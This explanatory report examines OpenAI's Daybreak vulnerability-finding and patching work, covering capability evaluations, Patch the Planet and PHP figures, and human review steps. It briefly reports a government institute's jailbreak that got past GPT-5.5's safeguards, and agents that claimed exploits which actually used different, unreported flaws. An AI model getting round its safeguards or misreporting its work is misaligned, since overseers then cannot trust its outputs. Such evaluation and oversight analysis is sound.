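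Other tests measured how well GPT-5.5 attacks computer networks. It passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated scenarios and GPT-5.4 passed 11, but a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also examined GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4 percent for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were about 13 and 20 points respectively, so the ranges overlap and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

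The institute also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 never did, and the best result for any model was three in ten. The institute concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once it had access. The simulation left out many defences that real networks have, and GPT-5.5 failed a separate simulation based on an industrial control system.

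Experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tried GPT-5.5 on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws. However, GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on the center's benchmarks.

These network tests provide little evidence about code repair, but they help explain why OpenAI restricts access. The UK institute also tested the model's safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model around them, that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

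### How later models compare

GPT-5.5's scores date from the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's models improved quickly over the following months.

| Model | Released | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 25.95% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | June 2026 | 39.5% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 30.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 42.4% | 85.4% |

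OpenAI ran the two newest models on ExploitGym without the six-hour limit, but says this made little difference because the models work quickly. OpenAI left CyberGym out of its September results.

Less than three weeks after the full release of the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol beat it at discovering flaws. GPT-5.5-Cyber stayed ahead at exploiting them until GPT-6 Astra overtook it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) keeps Sol's rating at High, but OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

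Models may do well on old flaws partly because their training data included them. The CyberGym researchers found no strong sign of this in 2025, but OpenAI was concerned enough to test Astra on newer flaws. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, another benchmark of known flaws, but 39 percent on a new version with 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. The three benchmarks that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 also consist of old flaws, so GPT-5.5's scores may overstate how well it does on code that was not in its training data.

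Independent tests show a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular uses CyScenarioBench to test how well models carry out long attacks. GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for Astra.

The UK institute spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the Astra models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended.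 A real attacker would also need to get into the network and evade any security team watching it.

A stronger model isn't always more useful to a defender. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it would review code and write patches but would not create proof-of-concept exploits. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access was therefore more helpful for reproducing a suspected flaw until OpenAI relaxed Astra's safeguards for Daybreak customers.

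## What has the pipeline found and fixed so far?

OpenAI has published results from customers' scans, from its own research on operating systems and browsers, and from Patch the Planet. The largest count is about a thousand times the smallest, mostly because the counts measure different things. A "fixed finding" in a customer's repository may be a suspected flaw that no person looked at, while an accepted patch in Patch the Planet is one that an open-source project's maintainers merged.

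### Customer scans

In March 2026, OpenAI said the Codex Security beta had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside repositories over 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one critical finding for every 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding for every 114. OpenAI didn't say how many of these findings customers had confirmed or fixed.

OpenAI says the cloud version scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases between its March preview and 22 June. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. Over 500,000 more had "automatically been determined to be fixed", which could mean that a developer merged Codex Security's patch, wrote a different one, or deleted the feature for an unrelated reason.

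OpenAI didn't explain how the cloud version sets this status. If it compares scans, as the command-line tool does, some of the 500,000 could be flaws that a later scan missed, or false positives that didn't reappear. A graphic in OpenAI's announcement shortens this to "500K+ Fixed findings". The 70,000 are better evidence because a person marked each one as fixed, though possibly without testing it.

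Neither number gives a fix rate, because OpenAI didn't publish the total number of findings. Customers had dealt with nearly all of them if there were 600,000, but about a ninth if there were five million.

At the rates in the March figures, 30 million commits would produce about 20,000 critical and 264,000 high-severity findings. Even if customers had fixed all of these, about half of the 570,000 fixed findings would still be medium or low severity. This is only a rough estimate, because the rates may have changed as new customers joined.

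Customers have given few figures of their own. NETGEAR, which makes network equipment, called the findings clear and comprehensive in a statement in OpenAI's March announcement, but gave no count. OpenAI also says, again without a count, that vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, has used Codex Security to find and patch issues as part of its normal work.

### Flaws that outsiders have recorded

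Public vulnerability records (CVEs) are a smaller but more reliable source, because someone outside OpenAI usually has to accept a report before an entry appears. OpenAI scans the open-source software it depends on, and by March it had reported critical flaws to projects including OpenSSH, GnuTLS, libssh and GOGS, a program for hosting code repositories. OpenAI counted 14 CVEs, two of which other researchers had also reported, but its list of examples has 16 CVE numbers.

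Nine of those 16 are not memory errors. They include the session flaw from the first section, a way around two-factor authentication in GOGS, and a database connection that didn't check the server's identity. These findings partly fill a gap left by the benchmarks in the previous section. But they came before GPT-5.5, so they are evidence for the scanning method and not for that model.

Later records do mention GPT-5.5. CIRCL's *Contributors*, a page in a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists who is credited in public advisories. In August 2026, four advisories credited the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, 18 credited OpenAI Security Research, and 26 credited a Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI. These counts may overlap because an advisory can credit several contributors.

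### Operating systems and browsers

OpenAI's researchers also use the models to examine some of the world's most heavily reviewed software. Outsiders can check some of the results OpenAI published in June more fully than others.

| Software | What OpenAI reported | Who confirmed it | Patched, by OpenAI's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 24 exploits that give an ordinary user full control, and 8 proofs of concept that leak information | OpenAI's system, by running them | Not stated |
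| OpenBSD | A 23-year-old memory flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control | OpenAI researchers | Not stated |
| FreeBSD | 34 vulnerabilities, and 7 proofs of concept for taking full control | OpenAI researchers | Not stated |
| Safari | More than 10 exploitable flaws after about a week's work | No outside confirmation named | Reported, but no patch mentioned |
| Firefox | One flaw in the part that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages | Mozilla, by patching it | Yes |

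Researchers at Calif, a security firm that works on Patch the Planet, separately used Codex to find several FreeBSD flaws and wrote exploits to prove the flaws were real. OpenAI also reported flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, some of them only days old.

The Firefox flaw, CVE-2026-8390, which OpenAI found with GPT-5.5 while testing the model's safety, has the strongest outside evidence. Mozilla released the patch two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating new attacks. OpenAI says the patch prompted five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit at the contest. If OpenAI is right about why the teams withdrew, skilled people had already found the same flaw and could exploit it, so the fix removed a real danger.

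OpenAI reported many more flaws with a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In August, it said the model had identified more than 400 flaws in a well-known operating system kernel that could help an attacker gain greater privileges. According to SecurityBrief UK, the model had also found three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five vulnerabilities in a widely used mobile operating system. OpenAI withheld the products' names while it worked with their developers on fixes, so outsiders couldn't check these claims at the time.

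#### The Linux run in October

In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a search of the Linux kernel with a then-unreleased cyber model, probably GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced the next day. Agents first picked out the 7 percent of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters most for security. Other agents then searched it, tried to reproduce the vulnerabilities they found, wrote exploits and drafted patches. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the count at each stage.

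| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Reproduced in isolated virtual machines | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that give an ordinary user full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Patched in the main Linux code after ten days | 61 |

The agents reproduced about 75 percent of the suspected flaws. Only about 3 percent of the rest apparently came from a mistake in the model's analysis, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The October run demonstrated far more flaws than the June run, but it used a stronger model and a more elaborate process, so the model alone doesn't explain the improvement.

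As in ExploitGym, a working exploit didn't always use the reported flaw. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different, unknown flaw. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the reported flaw.

The title of OpenAI's post overstates the progress on repairs. When the ten days of scanning and analysis ended, the main Linux code had patches for about 6 percent of the 948 flaws. Another 43 had patches waiting in a staging area, and people were reporting and discussing 299 more in public. The remaining 545, more than half, had no public sign of progress. OpenAI says it has since sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws at the Linux community's suggestion.

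It isn't clear how many of the 61 patches came in response to OpenAI's reports. Help Net Security treats the patches as a sign that maintainers worked fast, while TechRadar treats them as a sign that not all the flaws were new. Many people look for bugs in Linux, so the maintainers could have heard about some of these from someone else.

### Patch the Planet's first week

Patch the Planet provides better evidence about repairs because much of its work is public. Trail of Bits counted 64 pull requests and 51 issues (entries in a project's public list of problems) across 19 projects in the program's first week. By 22 June, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests (58 percent) and closed 19 of the issues with a fix (37 percent).

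Trail of Bits' engineers and their models wrote at most 28 of the 37 merged changes, based on the company's project-by-project list (Trail of Bits, 2026). Maintainers wrote all eight of the changes in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, and one of the merged fixes in go-jose, a library for signed and encrypted messages. Trail of Bits had privately reported problems in aiohttp, such as login details that it could send to the wrong site, and the maintainers wrote and merged the fixes within hours.

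The low share of closed issues has a similar explanation. Maintainers of the Go programming language asked the team to submit issues without patches, and 18 of the 32 issues still open are in Go. In the other projects, 19 of 33 issues had already led to a fix.

Several of the changes had little to do with security. RustCrypto, a collection of encryption libraries, merged ten changes to its code for arithmetic on very large numbers. Most corrected errors in the calculations or their limits, and one added support for storing numbers in other formats. For PyPI, which distributes Python packages, the team worked on a clearer confirmation message for administrators. Trail of Bits wrote that its best contributions were arguably neither bug fixes nor security fixes.

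The team added an automatic check for unsafe settings in the scripts that build and test python.org. The team also reported a "page not found" link that could send visitors to another website, a flaw similar to the open redirect in the earlier sections. The maintainers merged a fix that keeps the link on python.org's older site.

The public counts also leave out a lot of work, because several projects accept vulnerability reports only through private channels and most of the reports the team had sent that way were still private. Trail of Bits put the week's total at hundreds of bugs.

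### The totals since June

Patch the Planet has since grown to 72 codebases. The first row below comes from OpenAI's Daybreak page as it appeared in August. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports the October figures from Trail of Bits' public dashboard. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives the totals for early November.

| Date | Codebases | Issues found | Patches written | Patches accepted |
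|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 41 | 858 | 263 | 143 |
| 25 October 2026 | 68 | 1,995 | 679 | 466 |
| Early November 2026 | 72 | 2,055 | 679 | 472 |

In November, 33 percent of the issues had a patch, and maintainers had accepted 70 percent of the patches. Accepted patches equalled 23 percent of the issues, up from 17 percent in August.

These percentages are not success rates, because many of the issues are recent and developers may not have had time to fix them. If a team finds 100 issues a month and fixes each one three months later, then after four months it will have found 400 and fixed 100. That is a ratio of 25 percent, even though the team will eventually fix them all.

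Disclosure adds to the delay because maintainers of widely used software may keep a serious flaw private until they have a tested patch and the companies that depend on the software have had time to prepare. In October, OpenAI said it had found several other significant vulnerabilities and was still working on fixes, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

The 70 percent isn't an acceptance rate either. Trail of Bits lists 472 of its 679 patches as accepted and the other 207 as still open, with none rejected. Either maintainers had rejected none, or the count excludes rejected patches. Patches and issues may not correspond one to one, because a single change can fix several issues. The issues also vary in severity, and some may be ordinary bugs.

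The number of issues without a patch rose from 595 in August to 1,376 in November. Over those months, the Patch the Planet team found about 1,200 issues and wrote about 420 patches. Even with paid engineers, OpenAI's latest models and maintainers who asked for the help, it found flaws almost three times as fast as it wrote patches. This supports OpenAI's argument that repair is now the bottleneck, but also shows that Daybreak hasn't removed it.

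#### How good were the patches?

Trail of Bits checked more than 130 changes that maintainers had already merged for regressions, where a change breaks or slows something that worked before. According to Exame, the firm found 21. Sixteen affected the software's behavior, one made it slower, four broke the build or the tests, and none broke a security protection.

The regression rate is at most about 16 percent. Codex's patches failed much more often in the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, but the tasks there were harder and no person corrected the patches. Still, 21 regressions is a fairly high number for patches that both security engineers and maintainers had reviewed. Trail of Bits was checking its own work, and a longer search might find more.

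Maintainers have been positive about the reports. One wrote that the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had undergone a security audit the year before and many people had already scanned it with AI. Another called every finding correct and said the patches needed only minor changes. The same maintainer said other AI-written reports usually identified a real bug but misunderstood what the project was supposed to protect against. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, and the maintainers had received free help, so unhappy participants may be missing.

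### The PHP flaws

The best-known discovery from Patch the Planet is a flaw in PHP, which runs about 70 percent of websites. The flaw could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 at the request of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, and one of its researchers reported the flaw twelve days later. OpenAI says Calif found it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

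PHP's developers already knew about the underlying weakness. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's account, reports that a developer noticed signs of it in 2024 while fixing problems from an earlier audit. Nobody knew then how an attacker could use it, and other problems seemed more urgent. The proposed fixes could have broken existing programs, and the developers couldn't agree on one. After Calif's report showed concretely how to exploit the weakness, fixing it became their top priority.

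Several groups deserve credit for the discovery. OpenAI's researchers independently identified the same cause on the day of Calif's report. On 24 August, the security company Wiz reported another way to attack PHP, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. @IT lists Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the tools used in the investigation. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the security consultant Daniel Card points out that a person decided where Calif's model should look.

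Three groups found ways to attack PHP within about seven weeks, which suggests that criminals with similar models could soon have done the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* mentions an argument that nobody could ever have exploited the flaws without AI, which may be true of the two years before the audit.

The repair took much longer than the search. PHP's maintainers led it, with technical help from OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others, and it required major changes to the language's core. They released fixed versions on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's first report. By then the work covered two vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

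The release went badly. The maintainers had planned it for 22 October, but details began to spread on social media on 20 October, so they moved it forward. Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack. Chainguard, which had received the fix early, released software containing it before the official announcement. Attackers could therefore study the fix before most people could install it.

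Many sites also had no simple way to update. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 73 percent of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. @IT reports that the PHP project took the unusual step of publishing source code with minimal fixes for three of these old versions, but someone still had to build it into software each site could install. People who rented space on a shared server had to wait for the hosting company.

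The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who couldn't patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution.

About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Most of the break-ins involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Some experts now think people overestimated the danger, because the attack is harder to carry out on a live site than in a demonstration. An attacker who wants full control has to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server. But early break-ins may have gone unnoticed, so the final number could be higher.

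The PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, blamed the two-year delay on a lack of resources and on its decision-making. It is changing its rules so that developers can settle such disputes by majority vote. Between July and the autumn, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

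## Which decisions are left to people?

OpenAI promises that Daybreak keeps access and action "under human control". For the open redirect in the login form, that control consists of seven decisions. The first is which code to scan, and the last is whether the fix has reached the live site.

### From the target to the severity rating

In the cloud version, a company's administrators decide who may use Codex Security and who may set up scans. The people who set up scans use menus to choose the repository, the branch and how far back in the history to scan. The menus don't show whether the company may test everything the code connects to. For example, a company may own its login server but rent the service that checks passwords from another firm. OpenAI tells users to scan only code they own or have authority to assess, and not to treat a finding as a reason to test unrelated targets.

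The reviewer next decides whether the threat model, a short, editable summary, is right. It might record that strangers can reach the login form but omit that the server adds a login token to the address when it sends customers back to a partner's app. The token would make the redirect much more serious, but if another repository handles that step, only the team can point it out. OpenAI says some users paste the threat model into Codex, discuss it there and copy the improved version back. This can help with the wording but can't supply the missing fact.

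After the scan, the reviewer can open a list of the ten most critical findings or a table of all of them. Each finding has its own page with a description, the commit and files involved, the relevant code, the reasoning about impact, and the validation steps with their output. For the redirect, the output would include the `Location` header that leads to another site. An engineer can check that header in a minute, but it takes longer to find out whether the site sends some users elsewhere on purpose, for example to partners. When a backlog alert depends on such a policy, the plugin marks it `needs_review`, and OpenAI tells the team to answer the open questions before changing any code.

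The reviewer judges severity separately and can change the proposed rating. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the product can use that correction to refine the threat model for later scans. The team then doesn't have to keep making the same correction, but a mistaken correction could also affect those scans. If a reviewer who doesn't know about the token marks the redirect as trivial, later scans may rank similar flaws too low.

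A recent example from curl shows how much these judgments depend on knowing the software. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects, sent curl's maintainers 45 reported vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all at low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four.

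41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, and the disagreement was mostly about whether the problem could hurt anyone. Stenberg has noticed that many AI-assisted reports combine curl's options in sequences that no real program is likely to use. A model can prove that such a sequence misbehaves, but judging whether it matters takes someone who knows how people use curl. The verdicts also reflect policy, because the project had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

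### The patch, the disclosure and the live site

Before approving a patch, the reviewer can read the diff, the new test, the commands Codex ran and a note of anything still unproven. OpenAI advises rejecting broad rewrites, unrelated cleanup and changes that weaken another security control. A reviewer new to the site would not learn from any of this that the site has a page called `/q&a`, which even the best of the three redirect patches would block.

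If the login code belongs to a library that others use, someone has to decide whom to tell about the vulnerability, when, and in how much detail. If only one company runs the code, there may be nobody outside to warn. The plugin can prepare up to 25 findings as tickets, or a single finding as a private draft advisory on GitHub, but it never publishes an advisory. It shows the exact text and destination and waits for approval, and a change to either requires a new preview. OpenAI's *Export and track security findings* warns that a draft's description will eventually become public, so the reviewer should first remove credentials and unnecessary exploit details.

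Deciding when to disclose a vulnerability is harder. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, keeping only high- and critical-severity ones private. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a weakness before users get the fix. But it also lets outsiders help assess each public report and check the fix before release. Other maintainers could reasonably choose differently, depending on who uses their software and how many people would help.

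Finally, someone has to confirm that the fix is running. For the company's own site, an engineer can repeat the test logins on the live server. A library's maintainers usually can't do the equivalent. Stenberg explains to Windows users who find an old copy of curl's library on their computers that the project can't identify which program uses it or replace it for them. The computer's owner has to find the program, and the program's makers have to release a new version.

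### What the product enforces

OpenAI's software enforces some of these decisions, but it only recommends others.

| Decision | What the software enforces | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Cloud scans need a connected repository and a user with permission | Making sure the company may test it |
| Threat model | Nothing, since scans can run on the unedited draft | Reading and correcting it |
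| Finding | Backlog triage doesn't start repairs or close tickets | Checking the evidence |
| Severity | Nothing | Correcting the rating |
| Patch | The cloud version doesn't change the repository on its own | Reading the diff and reviewing the pull request |
| Disclosure | The plugin shows the text for approval and doesn't publish advisories | Choosing the time and removing sensitive details |
| Deployment | Verification doesn't close a finding | Releasing, installing and checking the fix |

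The rule about the repository is the firmest, and OpenAI repeats it in several documents. But it doesn't require anyone to read a patch. An engineer could turn 50 patches into pull requests without reading any of them, and the repository's settings determine whether a second person has to approve them.

The approval step for tickets and advisories may be weaker than the table suggests. It is defined in a skill file, so it depends at least partly on the model following instructions. Codex has separate approval controls for tools that can change other systems, and OpenAI says calls always need approval when the tool labels them as destructive.

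Automation removes some of the steps where a person would decide. The automated job that fixes everything it finds in a code change doesn't wait for anyone to accept a finding. Scans with the command-line tool run with the user's own permissions on the computer and, according to OpenAI, "don't pause for approval". In both cases, people can still control what gets merged, but only if the company's reviewers actually examine the code.

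### Patch the Planet's extra reviewers

Patch the Planet puts experts between the model and the maintainers, who make the decisions. At the start of each project, maintainers explain what they need, which parts of the code earlier reviews covered and which have had little attention. They can ask for help with validation, patches, automated checks or longer-term engineering. A Trail of Bits engineer then spends a full week on the code.

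OpenAI says that before a maintainer sees a suspected vulnerability, engineers reproduce the evidence, compare the claim with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They then write a patch in the form the maintainers prefer, unless the maintainers would rather write their own. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. HackerOne provides a shared system for tracking reports.

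Removing duplicates is the easiest of these jobs to automate. Trail of Bits finds that even simple AI tools do it well by comparing a new report with the open ones, especially when the tools also compare the affected lines of code. Filtering out false positives and correcting severity are harder because both depend on what each project promises its users.

Most published comments from maintainers are on Trail of Bits' own site. One maintainer liked the opening conversation because it gave the engineers context about past reviews. Another was glad to hand triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer, who found old bugs that several audits and an extensive AI search had missed. A third said the work had brought up design decisions, some as much as 30 years old, that the project should document. Some of the favorable comments also suggest a heavy workload, as one project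 now has hundreds of reports to act on and another expects to need a while to get through its findings.

Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* gives a less enthusiastic account, which Trail of Bits did not select. An engineer spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. The maintainers treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

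Stenberg doesn't say how many of the issues Trail of Bits had presented as vulnerabilities, so one in 22 isn't an error rate. It is also hard to find anything new in curl, because its maintainers already use Codex Security and three other AI tools. But the false positives are significant because OpenAI says engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it. Either the engineers missed these errors, or they and the maintainers disagreed about what counts as a flaw.

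Stenberg (2026) writes in *A human in control* that people decide every merge in curl. He considers AI reviewers too weak to replace human ones, who catch different problems and keep changes consistent with the project's design. He also wants to keep understanding how curl works, because that helps him debug it and make better decisions. But when people can find no more problems in a complicated change, AI reviewers often find another issue or two, and he says most are worth fixing.

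### When one model does every step

Hyrax, which sells a competing product, objects in *AI writes the bug and the patch* (2026) that the same kind of model now finds a flaw, writes the fix and helps to validate it. Its claim that this removes every independent check before a merge is too strong, because the same article describes how Trail of Bits' engineers check each finding. The article is more convincing on the narrower point that these engineers come from one organisation, work fast and use the same family of models to check what those models produced.

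The redirect patch that rejects only `%2F` shows how an error could pass through every step. If the model treats `%2F` as the whole problem, it will probably use only `%2F` in its attack and its regression test too. Every check then passes because they all rely on the same incomplete diagnosis.

Something similar happened with one of the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl. The report listed curl's correct behavior as the flaw and recommended replacing it with a method that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The maintainers rejected the report because they knew which behavior was right.

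OpenAI's main safeguard is to run the code. This shows whether a program actually sends the browser to another site, for example, so a model can't easily invent a successful attack if someone checks the output. But a test checks only what it was written to check, and one that the model wrote from a mistaken account of the flaw isn't much of an independent check. Tests that developers wrote separately are better. In the study by Le and colleagues, about a third of the AI patches that had stopped the original attack failed such tests.

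The fresh agent that reviews each patch may also help, since it can't simply accept the first agent's reasoning. But if both run on the same model, they may miss the same problems. Trail of Bits went further in its Rust search by using judges with different models.

The engineers are also delegating some of their own checking to AI agents. Trail of Bits has published two plugins that let engineers use agents to write patches and look for regressions. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it strengthens Hyrax's objection because the engineer then relies on a model's description of both the fix and its side effects.

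Outsiders also check the fixes, usually after the release. According to Stenberg, whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers use AI to look for mistakes in the fixes and similar flaws in nearby code. They use a range of models and have no reason to defend the original patch. He hopes that handling minor vulnerabilities in public will allow this scrutiny to happen before the release.

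### How well do people review?

Human review is only a strong safeguard if people catch the mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied ordinary software changes in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades changes with automatic tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or ask for more work, and whether the main reason was that it didn't do its job, broke other code, or was poor-quality code. METR concluded that maintainers wouldn't merge many of the changes that pass the tests. The maintainers noticed problems the tests had missed, which supports keeping people in the process.

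METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so they would have sent back about 15 changes that were already part of the software. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. The adjustment is fair to the models, but the rejections show how much a verdict can depend on who reviews a change and when.

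Reviewers can also miss simple mistakes. *Trust but verify* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study of code by autonomous coding agents in which security bots and human reviewers together missed 81.1 percent of leaked credentials, such as passwords written directly into the code. The figure combines bots and people, and doesn't measure how closely anyone looked. Vaughan recommends running a credential scanner each time Codex writes a file and blocking the change if it finds a secret. A fixed rule is probably more reliable than a tired reviewer here, because leaked credentials have a recognisable form.

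Researchers disagree about how much human review AI patches need. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gave models a mixture of correct and incorrect information about each flaw. On average, only 26 percent of the patches removed the vulnerability without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the application, though results varied greatly between codebases. Including incorrect information made the test realistic, because Codex Security can also start a repair from a mistaken explanation of the flaw.

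Trail of Bits says the study misrepresents AI patching. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that the study has no human baseline for its 26 percent figure, because it didn't measure how often people write a correct fix from the same information. The flyingpenguin piece also says the automatic grader behind some of the figures was wrong about one time in three. The study's remark that developers have a good chance of catching wrong guidance was the researchers' impression from experience.

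The same critique gives two examples of human error. Linux kernel maintainers merged a fix with an off-by-one error. The maintainers of the web server freenginx rejected a Trail of Bits patch and wrote their own, which contained a bug that let a visitor crash the program. Leaving the decision to maintainers doesn't guarantee a better patch. Two examples can't show how often this happens, though, and Trail of Bits has an obvious interest in the argument.

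None of these studies measures how well engineers notice mistakes when they review a Codex Security finding with its evidence and patch, which is the situation that matters most for Daybreak. The evidence could help them, but it could also make them less suspicious, because a passing test looks convincing even when it tests the wrong thing. Researchers could test this by adding known errors to some patches and counting how many the reviewers catch.

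### More reports than reviewers

By the spring of 2026, the organisations that receive vulnerability reports were running out of time to review them carefully. In March, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million with funding from software companies. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80 percent of the payouts rewarded discoveries and 20 percent supported repairs, a balance that no longer suited the pace of AI-assisted discovery.

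Other programmes had a simpler problem with bad reports. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounties in April. Curl had ended its paid scheme in January, when Stenberg complained of an explosion of worthless AI reports.

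The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* reports that submissions across HackerOne's whole platform reached 46,947 in March, 76 percent more than a year earlier. Only about a quarter were valid and exploitable, so people or software had to examine and set aside roughly 35,000 of that month's reports.

Better reports have still left curl's maintainers with a heavy workload. By April, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, and their quality was high. He now says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl received over a few months in the autumn involved AI, and most were accurate. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and its key maintainers felt close to their limit.

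An accurate report can take more work than a false one. Maintainers can close a false report once they have disproved it, but a real vulnerability needs a fix, a CVE number, an advisory and a place in a release. Even a trivial vulnerability is hard to ignore, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and another organisation could issue the number if curl's maintainers refused. Codex Security's validation step spares reviewers the work of disproving false reports but leaves them with more real vulnerabilities to handle.

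The format of the reports adds to maintainers' work. Stenberg says AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, and he would like a person to explain the problem briefly at the top. He does welcome the working proofs of concept that many reports now include, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce. A few of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the batch of 45, eleven of the bugs in it were still open.

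HackerOne presents Patch the Planet as a response to the same imbalance that led it to pause the bounty. OpenAI pays for the experts, so maintainers get validated reports and tested patches for free. But the dedicated engineer stays for only a week. Afterwards, a project has six months of ChatGPT Pro, conditional access to Codex Security, and Trail of Bits' tools for sorting reports. Its maintainers still have to decide what to merge.

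## Does it build security in from the start of development?

OpenAI launched Daybreak on the premise that developers should build defence into software from the beginning, making it "resilient by design", as well as finding and patching vulnerabilities. In June, OpenAI said more specifically that it wanted to stop new vulnerabilities from reaching live systems and give every developer the equivalent of a security engineer.

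These statements could describe three kinds of work. Prevention means choosing a design or programming language that rules out a whole class of flaws. Early detection means catching a flaw in a new change before anyone merges it. Faster repair means finding and fixing flaws already in the software. Most of Daybreak's tools do early detection or faster repair, and few help with prevention.

### What "secure by design" means

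CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs a programme called Secure by Design. CISA's *Secure Your Products* describes the approach as moving much of the security burden to technology providers, which reduces the chance that customers will suffer an attack because they misconfigured a product or installed a patch too late. According to the *Secure by Design Pledge*, a voluntary commitment for software makers, most exploited vulnerabilities belong to classes that makers can often prevent at scale, such as SQL injection and memory errors.

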